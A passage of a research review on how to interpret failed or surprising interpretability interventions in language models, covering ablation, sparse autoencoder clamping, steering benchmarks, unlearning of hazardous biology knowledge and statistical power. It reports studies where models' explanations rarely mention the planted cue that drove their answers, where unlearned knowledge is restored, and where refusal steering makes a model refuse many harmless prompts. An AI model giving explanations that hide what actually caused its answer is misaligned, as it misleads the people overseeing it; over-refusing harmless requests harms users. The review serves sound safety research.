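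The straight lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths not used to fit them, which is good evidence against sudden switching in these models. But the study covers one task and one token position, and the researchers selected parts whose outputs were associated with words for truth and falsity. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda had found, so the two studies may be measuring slightly different things.

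Whichever account is right, self-repair alone is usually not enough to explain a null result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if backups restore 70% of the effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Self-repair must be nearly perfect to hide a component completely, which does happen but is not typical.

### What zero and mean ablation remove

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. A head's output is μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over a reference set of prompts and δ(x) is the part that varies with the prompt x. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

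Mean ablation can therefore miss a component whose contribution is constant. If every prompt in the reference set should be followed by a name, a head that always signals "a name comes next" has a large μ and almost no δ(x). Replacing its output with the average changes nothing, even if the model needs the signal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this as an advantage for isolating a narrow task, because mean ablation leaves general abilities such as grammar intact. But a null result under mean ablation applies only to what varies across the reference prompts.

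Zero ablation has the opposite weakness. Zero is often an unusual value for a component, so inserting it can do damage of its own. If a neuron's activation is 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones, the neutral value is 3. Setting the neuron to zero pushes it past 2 and exaggerates the "false" signal instead of removing it.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, estimated how much of the damage from ablation comes from the replacement value. They separate "deletion", the loss of information about the prompt, from "spoofing", the harm done by a misleading replacement. Any constant deletes the same information, so they searched for the constant that did the least damage and attributed any extra damage from other constants to spoofing. For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 small, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0%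 as much as mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing caused most of the damage from zero ablation on that task.

This makes zero ablation a poor way to show that a component is important but makes a null result more convincing. If even a crude replacement leaves the model's predictions unchanged, the model did not need the component on those prompts. One exception is when two effects cancel. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token, because the rescaling outweighed the loss of the head's contribution.

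Sparse autoencoder features are a special case because they are inactive on most text, which makes zero their usual value. Mueller accepts zero ablation as principled for them. If zeroing a feature does nothing, an odd replacement value is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

### Setting a biology feature to zero

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models by suppressing biology-related features, while leaving everything else intact. As a proxy for this knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For gemma-2b-it, this left 172 questions.

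They first examined one feature that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, it was active mainly on the correct option. Farrell and colleagues clamped it to various values wherever it was active:

| Clamped value | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The correct answer keeps a probability above 99% |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability starts to move to one of the wrong answers |
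| About −20 | The wrong answer has a probability above 99% |

The model's accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until the clamp went beyond −30.

The null result at zero is good evidence that the model doesn't need this feature to answer the question. It is much weaker evidence about whether the feature represents biology, or whether the model uses it at all. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why ablating a single feature often produces false negatives. A sparse autoencoder may split one concept across several features, so the others remain when a researcher removes one. The model can also recover the same information from other tokens. In a preliminary check on a different Gemma model, they found that ablating one feature rarely changed a behaviour they already knew was tied to it.

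Removing a whole group of features can have a much larger effect. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) zeroed 20 features associated with birds in an image classifier. Its accuracy on birds fell by 95 to 99 percentage points, while its accuracy on other classes barely changed. A ten-class image classifier is a much simpler case than a language model's knowledge of biology, but the result shows that zeroing features can work when the group covers enough of the concept.

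The success at −20 still does not show that the feature is necessary. The feature's activation is never negative in normal use, and its highest recorded value was 10.88. Clamping it to −20 therefore pushes the model in the opposite direction, with nearly twice the feature's highest recorded strength. The model also became confident in a wrong answer, whereas we might expect a model that had only lost the knowledge to guess. Farrell and colleagues recognise that replacing an answer differs from destroying knowledge. They do have some evidence that the feature's meaning matters, because when they tried randomly chosen features active on the same question, some had no effect and others had large side effects.

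### Many features and random directions

One feature affects only some questions, so Farrell and colleagues next clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in the second model, gemma-2-2b-it. They chose features that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely active on Wikipedia text. They compared clamping with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on text it should forget and preserves them on other text.

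Clamping and RMU could both reduce accuracy on the biology questions to similar levels, but clamping did more damage to performance on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. On ordinary web text, clamping seemed to do less damage than RMU, so which method has smaller side effects depends on the measure. The paper concludes that clamping has "similar or larger" side effects overall.

This failure mostly counts against the features and the way the researchers used them. RMU suppresses the answers in this model with little effect on history or geography, so the knowledge is at least partly separable from everything else. The selected features may have been too broad, or the clamps too strong. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so Farrell and colleagues say that either the autoencoders or the intervention would have to improve.

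They also tested whether the directions mattered by clamping randomly chosen features, while still using the original biology features to decide when to intervene. In gemma-2-2b-it, the random features produced much less unlearning and did more damage to ordinary text, so the biology directions contributed something specific. In gemma-2b-it, the random features worked as well as the real ones, so any large change to the activations at the right moment might have been enough. The biology features in that model were useful for recognising when a question was about biology, but the experiment is not evidence that their directions carried the knowledge.

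The autoencoders also differed between the two models, so it is unclear whether the model or the autoencoder explains the difference. Either way, a researcher who had run this control only on gemma-2-2b-it would have been too confident in the method.

### Biology features as a detector

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) deliberately separated detection from intervention in gemma-2-2b, the version of the second model without chat training. One method clamped the biology features as before but raised the activation level that triggered the clamp, so that it would interfere with fewer harmless tokens. The other used ten biology features only as a detector. If any of them rose above 0.05, the method clamped a different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500.

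To compare methods, they first calculated how much knowledge each one left intact, allowing for the 25% that guessing would score:

retention = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25), with a maximum of 1

They then multiplied the retention of general knowledge by 1 minus the retention of hazardous knowledge. They call the product "alignment", although it measures only this trade-off.

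| Method | Hazardous knowledge retained | General knowledge retained | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.8065 |
| Clamping the biology features | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.7964 |
| Clamping the refusal feature | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.8226 |

The refusal clamp has the highest score, but it leads RMU by only 0.016. Chance variation on the 1,273 biology questions alone gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The clamp also lost 12% of the model's general knowledge, while RMU lost none, so someone who cared more about keeping it would choose RMU. Khoriaty and colleagues also selected their features by comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology, but trained RMU to preserve only Wikipedia text. They acknowledge that this may slightly inflate their method's score on subjects that touch on biology.

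The result counters Farrell and colleagues' pessimism about the engineering by showing that clamping can compete with RMU on this test. But it does not confirm the original hypothesis that the features carried biological knowledge and that suppressing them would therefore remove that knowledge. The refusal method depends only on the weaker claim that the features are active when the topic is hazardous biology, and would work just as well if the knowledge were somewhere else.

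The refusal feature may also be mislabeled. If it promoted refusal, setting it to −500 should have made the model refuse less. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the clamped model with text designed to extract a hazardous answer, it produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. This suggests that the clamp disrupts the model whenever the detector is triggered. By Lakatos's criterion, this new account should make a prediction of its own. It predicts that clamping a random feature equally hard should work about as well. Farrell and colleagues' results with random features support that prediction in one model and count against it in the other.

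### Suppressed or deleted

Even a successful clamp leaves the weights unchanged. Farrell and colleagues note that the knowledge is still there, and Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the weights can switch the clamp off. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that knowledge suppressed by clamping can sometimes be recovered. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee deletion either. Farrell and colleagues cite work by Arditi and Chughtai in which removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations brought back a significant part of its original knowledge.

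Jang and colleagues tested how common this is with 12 unlearning methods in image classifiers. Each method was meant to make a classifier forget one class, such as birds. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the features most specific to that class, then moved those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original. If the classifier began to recognise birds again, they concluded the method had only suppressed the class.

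For eight of the 12 methods, restoration raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% in at least one of the three layers tested, on both datasets. One method, which trains the classifier on random labels for the forgotten class, had reduced accuracy on birds from near-perfect to 0%, and restoration brought it to 100%. Restoration worked even on a classifier retrained without the forgotten class, raising accuracy on birds from 0% to as much as 99.6%, apparently because retraining started from a model that had already learned about birds from a much larger set of images.

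These results show that 0% accuracy is poor evidence of deletion, but the restoration test doesn't establish that the unlearned model still extracts information about birds from a picture. Jang and colleagues took the bird features' values from the original model and amplified the difference tenfold, so the experiment itself supplied that information. Its success shows that the unlearned model's later layers can still turn the information into the answer "bird".

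The failures to restore are ambiguous too. EU-K, a method that resets some of the layers, stayed at 0% in every test, and the paper counts this as effective deletion. But restoration would also fail if the information were still present and the reset layers could no longer read it. It would help to check whether the unlearned model's bird features still respond to pictures of birds when nothing is copied into the model.

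## What does it mean when clamping a feature has the wrong effect?

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model with a single sparse autoencoder feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the feature as a combination of neurons that is active when the model encounters a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. The modified model brought up the bridge in answers to almost any question. When Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate".

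The demonstration ran for only 24 hours, but it suggested that researchers could control a model simply by finding the feature whose label names a behaviour and turning it up or down. The bridge was a favourable case, though, because the label of a feature that is active on text about a bridge is right as long as turning the feature up produces more text about the bridge. It is much less obvious what turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" should do.

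### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) quantitatively tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. It steered the model with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured the effect on every evaluation. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions changed little for any feature between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, so the paper looked for effects on bias only within it.

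The "gender bias awareness" feature was active on discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Anthropic suggests the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers. But greater awareness of bias would have explained a fall in the score just as well. Because the label did not imply a direction, neither result could have refuted it.

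The expected effects of the political features were clearer. Over the same range, a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a "left-wing political ideologies" feature lowered it by 47%. But the abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed that share by only 3.9%.

Anthropic concludes that a feature's label describes the contexts in which the feature activates and doesn't guarantee a matching effect on behaviour. This is unsurprising, because the standard training objective for sparse autoencoders has no term for a feature's effect on the output. Some labels did predict the effect. For example, turning up a "multiple perspectives and balance" feature reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested, including a 17% fall for age.

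The wrong effects may also have other causes. The researchers steered the model while it read the question as well as while it answered, which may have changed how it processed the question. In preliminary experiments, they also found that prompts had side effects comparable to those of the features. If an instruction to oppose abortion also shifts answers about immigration, the model itself links the two opinions, and a feature that shifts both may accurately reflect that link.

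### Prompting beats single features

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested steering on a much larger set of concepts. The task is to make a model work a given concept into its reply to an unrelated instruction. Another language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for whether it includes the concept, whether it addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The benchmark combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

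score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any of the ratings is zero. In the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, steering with one feature per concept scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Putting the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

A score near zero does not show what went wrong, because a feature that never evokes its concept gets the same score as one that evokes it only in gibberish. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, but better labels would not necessarily have helped. When they chose the features that best detected each concept in labelled examples, detection improved, but the steering scores were almost the same, at 0.186 and 0.143.

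A 2025 attempt to reproduce the bridge demonstration in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows how narrow the usable range of steering strengths can be. It used a layer-15 feature that was active on text about the Eiffel Tower. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the model was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. At the best overall strength, steering scored 0.44 on a version of the same scale, while a written instruction to mention the tower scored 1.67. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features at once was only marginally better than steering with one.

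The effect also depends on whether the feature is clamped or a constant amount of its direction is added. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping evoked the tower more often than adding did, without making the text less fluent. In Gemma, Wu and colleagues found that adding worked better, with an average score of 0.165 against 0.088 for clamping. Accounts of Anthropic's own method also differ. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) describes clamping the bridge feature to a high value, while Anthropic's later bias study describes adding a constant. A poor result with one operation is therefore weak evidence about the other.

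### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many of the features the benchmark used were the wrong ones. They distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which influence the words it writes. To tell them apart, they apply the logit lens to a feature's direction, list the 20 tokens it promotes most, and then calculate two scores.

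The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they turn the feature up strongly while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at its prediction for the next token:

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is that token's rank in the whole vocabulary, and V is the vocabulary size. The output score is high if turning the feature up makes the model likely to write one of the tokens the feature seems to promote.

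A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up far enough, the model began repeating "school", as if the previous word were "primary". That is the wrong effect if the label means "writes about primary things", but it is expected if later layers use the feature to identify the current word as "primary". By contrast, a layer-22 feature for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

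Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 randomly chosen features in two Gemma models. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, and few features had both. Features with high output scores also produced more of their promoted tokens in longer texts. This result is partly expected, because the output score tests whether the feature promotes those tokens. The benchmark is a better test because its judge checks for the labelled concept.

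### How much of the improvement comes from the filter?

The table gives the benchmark scores for Gemma-2-9B. The last three rows come from Arad and colleagues, who reran the experiment with single features and then dropped those with low output scores. They copied the scores for the other methods from the original benchmark.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
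| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Single features, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Single features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering produced only part of the two- to threefold improvement that the paper attributes to it, because the rerun had already raised the scores. At layer 20, the rerun added 0.102 and the filter another 0.253, so the filter accounts for 71% of the gain. At layer 31, the rerun added 0.247 and the filter only 0.083, or 25% of the gain.

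Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions or because ratings by a language model are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The way they averaged the ratings may matter even more. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the benchmark as calculating the harmonic mean for each reply and then averaging over replies. Arad and colleagues, according to their appendix, first average each rating over five replies and then take the harmonic mean.

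Averaging the ratings before taking their harmonic mean can never lower the score, and can raise it a lot. Suppose two of the five replies are gibberish about the concept, rated 2 for concept and 0 for the rest, and the other three are good replies that ignore the concept, rated 0 for concept and 2 for the rest. Every reply scores 0, so the benchmark's method gives 0. But the average ratings are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, and their harmonic mean is 1.03, close to the score for prompting. Real replies are unlikely to be this extreme, but steering often forces a choice between including the concept and writing well.

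The filtered scores are therefore not comparable with the scores copied from the benchmark, including the 0.401 for ReFT-r1 that they appear to exceed at layer 31. Comparing filtered with unfiltered features is fairer, because both sets of scores come from the same rerun. But the dataset pairs each concept with a particular feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept. The filtered score of 0.546 is an average over only the concepts that were kept, while the 1.075 for prompting covers all of them. The filter doesn't help anyone steer towards a concept whose feature was dropped.

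### Choosing features by their effects

Calculating an output score is itself a small trial intervention. The scores after filtering are still partly independent evidence, because the trial uses one neutral phrase and measures a single token, while the benchmark uses full replies to other instructions. By Lakatos's criterion, this makes the distinction between input and output features more than an excuse. It predicts that features that pass the trial will steer better on new tasks, and they did, clearly at layer 20 and modestly at layer 31. (The paper reports several thresholds, and at layer 20 a threshold of 0.01 did worse than 0.001, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.)

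The filter's success is evidence that a feature's effect in one setting helps to predict its effect in another. It does not support the broader, original expectation that a label based on what activates a feature would predict what the feature does, because the filter removes many of the features for which that expectation fails.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that activations are more informative than Arad and colleagues believe. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each tag, they looked for features that were active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag but rarely reached that share in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches, required a minimum output score, and chose each feature's clamping strength separately.

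On several of the 11 sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as high as the benchmark's LoRA, but lower than prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made little difference. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original automatic labels, so the new labels cannot explain the whole improvement. One reason may be that Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that stay active over much of a text. Such features follow the topic, whereas the "primary" feature responds to a single word.

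Their method has a similar selection problem. It starts with features that match a tag well, while a person who wants to steer a model usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. The method also worked poorly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some apparent failures were judging errors. When the researchers turned up a feature for Spain, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge scored it 0 on whether it included the concept.

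### One concept, many features

A concept split among several features can weaken a clamp, just as it can hide the effect of an ablation. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied methods that steer with about a hundred features or more at once. These methods rank features by how differently they activate on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, then use the highest-ranked ones.

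In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, adding more features from the ranked list raised the success rate at first, but it then levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues also combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th, and repeated the draw 32 times. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100 features. A few of the 32 would probably do so by chance, so this result alone is weak evidence that the ranking misses good features.

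The proposed improvement tests the idea more directly by replacing some of the listed features with others that point in similar directions, on the theory that these are fragments of the same concept. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points, and just five gains exceeded 2 points. Splitting probably does hide some useful features, but this fix recovers little. Similarly, adding seven more features for the tower in the Eiffel Tower experiment barely helped.

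### When the effect is right but the model gets worse

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted to make Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, clamped candidate features to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts, and picked the one that most consistently increased refusals. The table shows the effect of clamping it on harmful and harmless prompts from the Wild Guard dataset, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

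| Intervention | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% |

O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the feature for its effect on refusals, so the increase in refusals on similar prompts was expected. The drop in accuracy is more informative because they had not selected for it. Refusals didn't cause the drop, since the researchers found no cases of the model refusing to answer the test questions. Instead, the model chose option C far more often than the other options.

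To test whether refusal caused the loss of accuracy, the researchers clamped a feature that makes the model discuss Western philosophy. This could reduce accuracy even more, and in one case the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from holding a feature at a high value throughout the text rather than from a special link between refusal and general knowledge. A weaker clamp on a refusal feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did similar damage. It raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%.

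### Label, causal role and usefulness

A label such as "gender bias awareness" can mean that the feature is active on discussions of gender bias, or that turning it up makes the model behave in a certain way. If clamping the feature has the wrong effect on the bias score, that is not evidence against the first claim, because the feature is still a good detector of such discussions. It can refute the second claim, but only if the label predicts a particular change and the clamp is weak enough for the model to keep working normally.

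A feature can have a causal role even if clamping it has the wrong effect. The 21.6% shift in immigration answers suggests that later layers respond to the abortion feature, but not only in the way its label implies. A clamp with no effect does count against a causal role, but only weakly if the experimenter tried just one strength and one operation. Even a successful clamp leaves the feature's ordinary role uncertain if it goes beyond the normal range, as the clamp at −20 on the biology feature did. The best strength in the Eiffel Tower experiment was also about twice the feature's highest recorded activation. To learn what the model normally uses a feature for, a researcher has to change it within its usual range, on texts where it is already active.

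How useful it is to clamp a feature depends on the task and the alternatives. Clamping the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini has the effect its label predicts, but it is a poor safety measure if users also need correct answers. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage, but still consider it valuable for checking labels, where a drop in fluency matters less.

When clamping a feature has an unexpected effect, it makes sense to revise its label before discarding it. "Socially conservative opinions" would fit the abortion feature's effects better than "anti-abortion stance". If that label is right, clamping the feature should also shift answers about other issues that divide conservatives from liberals, such as gun control, but leave unrelated opinions alone. If it shifts unrelated opinions just as much, the new label is wrong too.

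## Which checks make a failure informative?

A failed intervention is informative only if the experiment would probably have shown an effect had the hypothesis been true. Researchers can check this step by step, starting with the explanations for the failure that are easiest to test. Suppose again that subtracting a direction d, thought to represent flattery, at layer 15 left the model as flattering as before.

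| Step | Check | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the unmodified model through the whole pipeline and read some answers. | If the scores don't match earlier runs or a person's reading, the code or the scoring is at fault. |
| 2 | Make a deliberately huge edit at layer 15 (a liveness check). | If the output stays the same, the edit isn't reaching the model. |
| 3 | Use the same method where it should work (a positive control). | If this fails too, the failure with d is no evidence about d. |
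| 4 | Try a list of strengths and layers written down in advance. | If flattery falls at another setting, and again on new questions, the original setting was wrong. |
| 5 | Push along matched random directions. | If they change flattery as much as d does, any effect of d is not specific. |
| 6 | Measure how much each edit changed the activations. | If the edits differ greatly in size, the comparison between directions is unfair. |
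| 7 | Train the best possible edit at layer 15. | If it works, the layer can control flattery, and d or the simple subtraction was at fault. If it fails, the layer is probably a poor place to intervene. |
| 8 | Try a second method at layer 15, such as copying in activations from a blunt answer. | If it works, the first method was at fault. If it fails, a weakness of one method is a less likely explanation. |

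The researchers studying needless questions found their parsing bug using step 1. Step 2 shows that the edit can affect the output, but not that the edit was strong enough in the real experiment.

A positive control has to match the real experiment closely. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, an ablation control detected only 7% of directions at layer 8 of Pythia-410M, but all of them at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. A researcher who ran the control only in the smaller model would have trusted null results from the larger one far too much.

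### "No significant effect" and "negligible"

"No significant effect" means the experiment could not distinguish the effect from zero. To show that an effect is negligible, the data must rule out every effect large enough to matter.

Suppose the researcher removes d in cases where the model flatters and counts how many answers become blunt. If none of n answers change, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate p is the value that would still give zero changes 5% of the time:

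(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When an intervention changes none of 12 answers, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of change is 22%, compared with 1.5% for none of 200. If the researcher decided beforehand that changing fewer than 5% of answers would be too little to matter, the second result shows that the effect is negligible and the first doesn't. Fifty-nine cases without a change would be enough. The calculation assumes independent cases, so 20 rewordings of each of ten questions would not count as 200.

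If some answers would change anyway, the researcher has to compare two rates. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and the minimum detectable effect is the smallest one that the experiment would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. With n answers per condition and an average rate of p, it is about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 answers per condition and a flattery rate near 50%, the minimum detectable effect is 14 percentage points, so the experiment would probably miss a fall from 50% to 40%. Using the same questions in both conditions usually makes smaller effects detectable, as does sampling several answers to each question. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example in which extra samples reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

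*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional stories sway a model's decisions, shows how much sample size matters. A test with 20 answers per condition could detect only differences of about 44 points or more, while a test with all 14,618 answers could detect differences as small as about 2 points. The observed difference was 0.3 points, well inside the ±3 points that the study treated as negligible.

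Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more useful than the minimum detectable effect. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested ways to help AI agents recover when their tools fail silently. It reports minimum detectable effects of 17 to 23 points for its control experiments and warns against reading their null results as equivalence. But the interval for one of those comparisons ran only from −5.3 to 5.3 points, apparently because the power calculation ignored the pairing between tasks that was used to calculate the interval.

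A null result needs a power calculation even when the positive controls pass. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and sound, an analysis of physiological responses in individual people gave a clean null result, and its positive controls passed. The researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. A control with a large effect shows that the equipment works, but not that the experiment can detect a small effect.

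Low statistical power can also make two similar effects look different. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that one patch had an effect above the detectable minimum and another did not. The researchers first read this as a difference in kind. They then increased the sample from 11 to 23, compared a restricted patch directly with the full one, and found only a difference in degree, with the restricted patch moving refusal less.

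Low power is a poor explanation for a large effect in the wrong direction, so such a result counts against the hypothesis much more than a noisy null does. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) removed a group of heads that its clustering method had proposed as a circuit. The effect differed from that of random removals by 5.6 standard deviations, but in the opposite direction to the prediction.

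### Strengths, controls and second methods

An edit can be too weak or too strong to measure a component's effect accurately. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, derives a limit on the measurement error for a push of size ε. It has the form

error ≤ aε + b/ε + c

The first term grows with the size of the push, ε, because the model responds less linearly to larger pushes. The second grows as ε shrinks, because dividing by a small ε magnifies any error in the measured change. The third is the remaining sampling error. The limit is lowest at ε = √(b/a), but researchers rarely know a and b, so they have to try several strengths.

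Researchers also have to account for the number of attempts. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories at six strengths. At strength 4, the ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero for steering in both directions, but after correction for multiple comparisons the p-values were 0.0549, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Steering had a significant effect in both directions after correction only at strengths 16 and 32.

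Random directions can have effects of their own. In the same study, one lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 points at strength 32, although the probe's direction had a much larger effect. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), pushes in random directions made some of the larger Qwen models drift towards English.

Random directions are also weak controls, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore matches its controls by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated material. It also uses three families of controls and includes positive controls to show that a good direction can pass.

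For step 7, a trained edit gives a useful upper limit on what a site can do. Wang and Veitch's trained edits succeeded at random attention heads where simple edits had failed, so the earlier failures had not ruled out those heads. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering along a fixed direction did not correct a model's medical errors, although a probe could detect them. Even shifting each case by the ideal average amount moved only 58% of cases closer to the correct group. A small neural network trained to make the edit improved accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 right answers wrong. The fixed direction was too simple, but the site also seems to offer little control.

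Trying a second method can show whether a failure depended on the first. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ablation supported the claimed role of 183 out of 405 sparse autoencoder features. Activating the features supported the claimed roles of 100 of the other 222, so almost half of those failures depended on the method. The second method needs its own null controls, though, because each extra method gives a feature another chance to pass by luck.

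The reasons for failure can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts into types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the model's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper concludes that the model did not represent the concept on those prompts. A badly chosen direction would produce the same pattern, so this conclusion needs a check like step 7.

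### Do explanations use a planted cue?

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Arshia Eftekharizadeh applied several of these checks to the question of whether a model explaining its answer uses the information that led to the answer or makes up a plausible reason. To create cases with a known cause, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions claiming that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong.

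The cue raised the rate at which models chose that option by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65 in Qwen3-8B and 64 in Llama-3.2-3B. The models' explanations credited the expert in only 1.8%, 6.4% and 0.4% of cases, respectively.

An explanation might depend on the cue without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models. Each question had a second version in which the expert favoured a different wrong option, but the model had to explain the same answer. Three kinds of evidence initially suggested that the explanation used the cue, but a separate control undercut each one.

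One hypothesis was that a few components carry most of the cue's effect. In preliminary work with another cue, which served as a positive control, 24 of 476 components accounted for 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random components. For explanations, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but 1.85 on another, below the required 2.0, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread.

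Copying activations from the computation of the answer into that of the explanation changed the measured output by 0.194, but copying activations from the version with the other cue changed it by 0.189. With sentence lengths better matched, the difference between the two effects was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Apparently, almost any activations copied from elsewhere would have had the effect. An earlier run had shown an effect of the expected size, but Eftekharizadeh traced it to a mismatch in length. Deleting the cue had put the copied activations out of line with the tokens.

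The most detailed test used a direction for the cue. Eftekharizadeh modelled an activation as

h = question effect + option effect + noise

Subtracting the activations for two versions of the same question removes the question's effect and leaves the difference between the two options. Directions estimated this way predicted differences on unseen questions with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Eftekharizadeh then erased the direction at the token just before the answer and measured how far the explanation's next-token predictions moved, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself.

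Erasing the direction had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the activity along the direction with activity from the other version had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue. The largest effect was 0.28%, in Llama-3.2-3B. This was reliably larger than the effect of random directions drawn to resemble typical activations, and many researchers would have stopped after that comparison.

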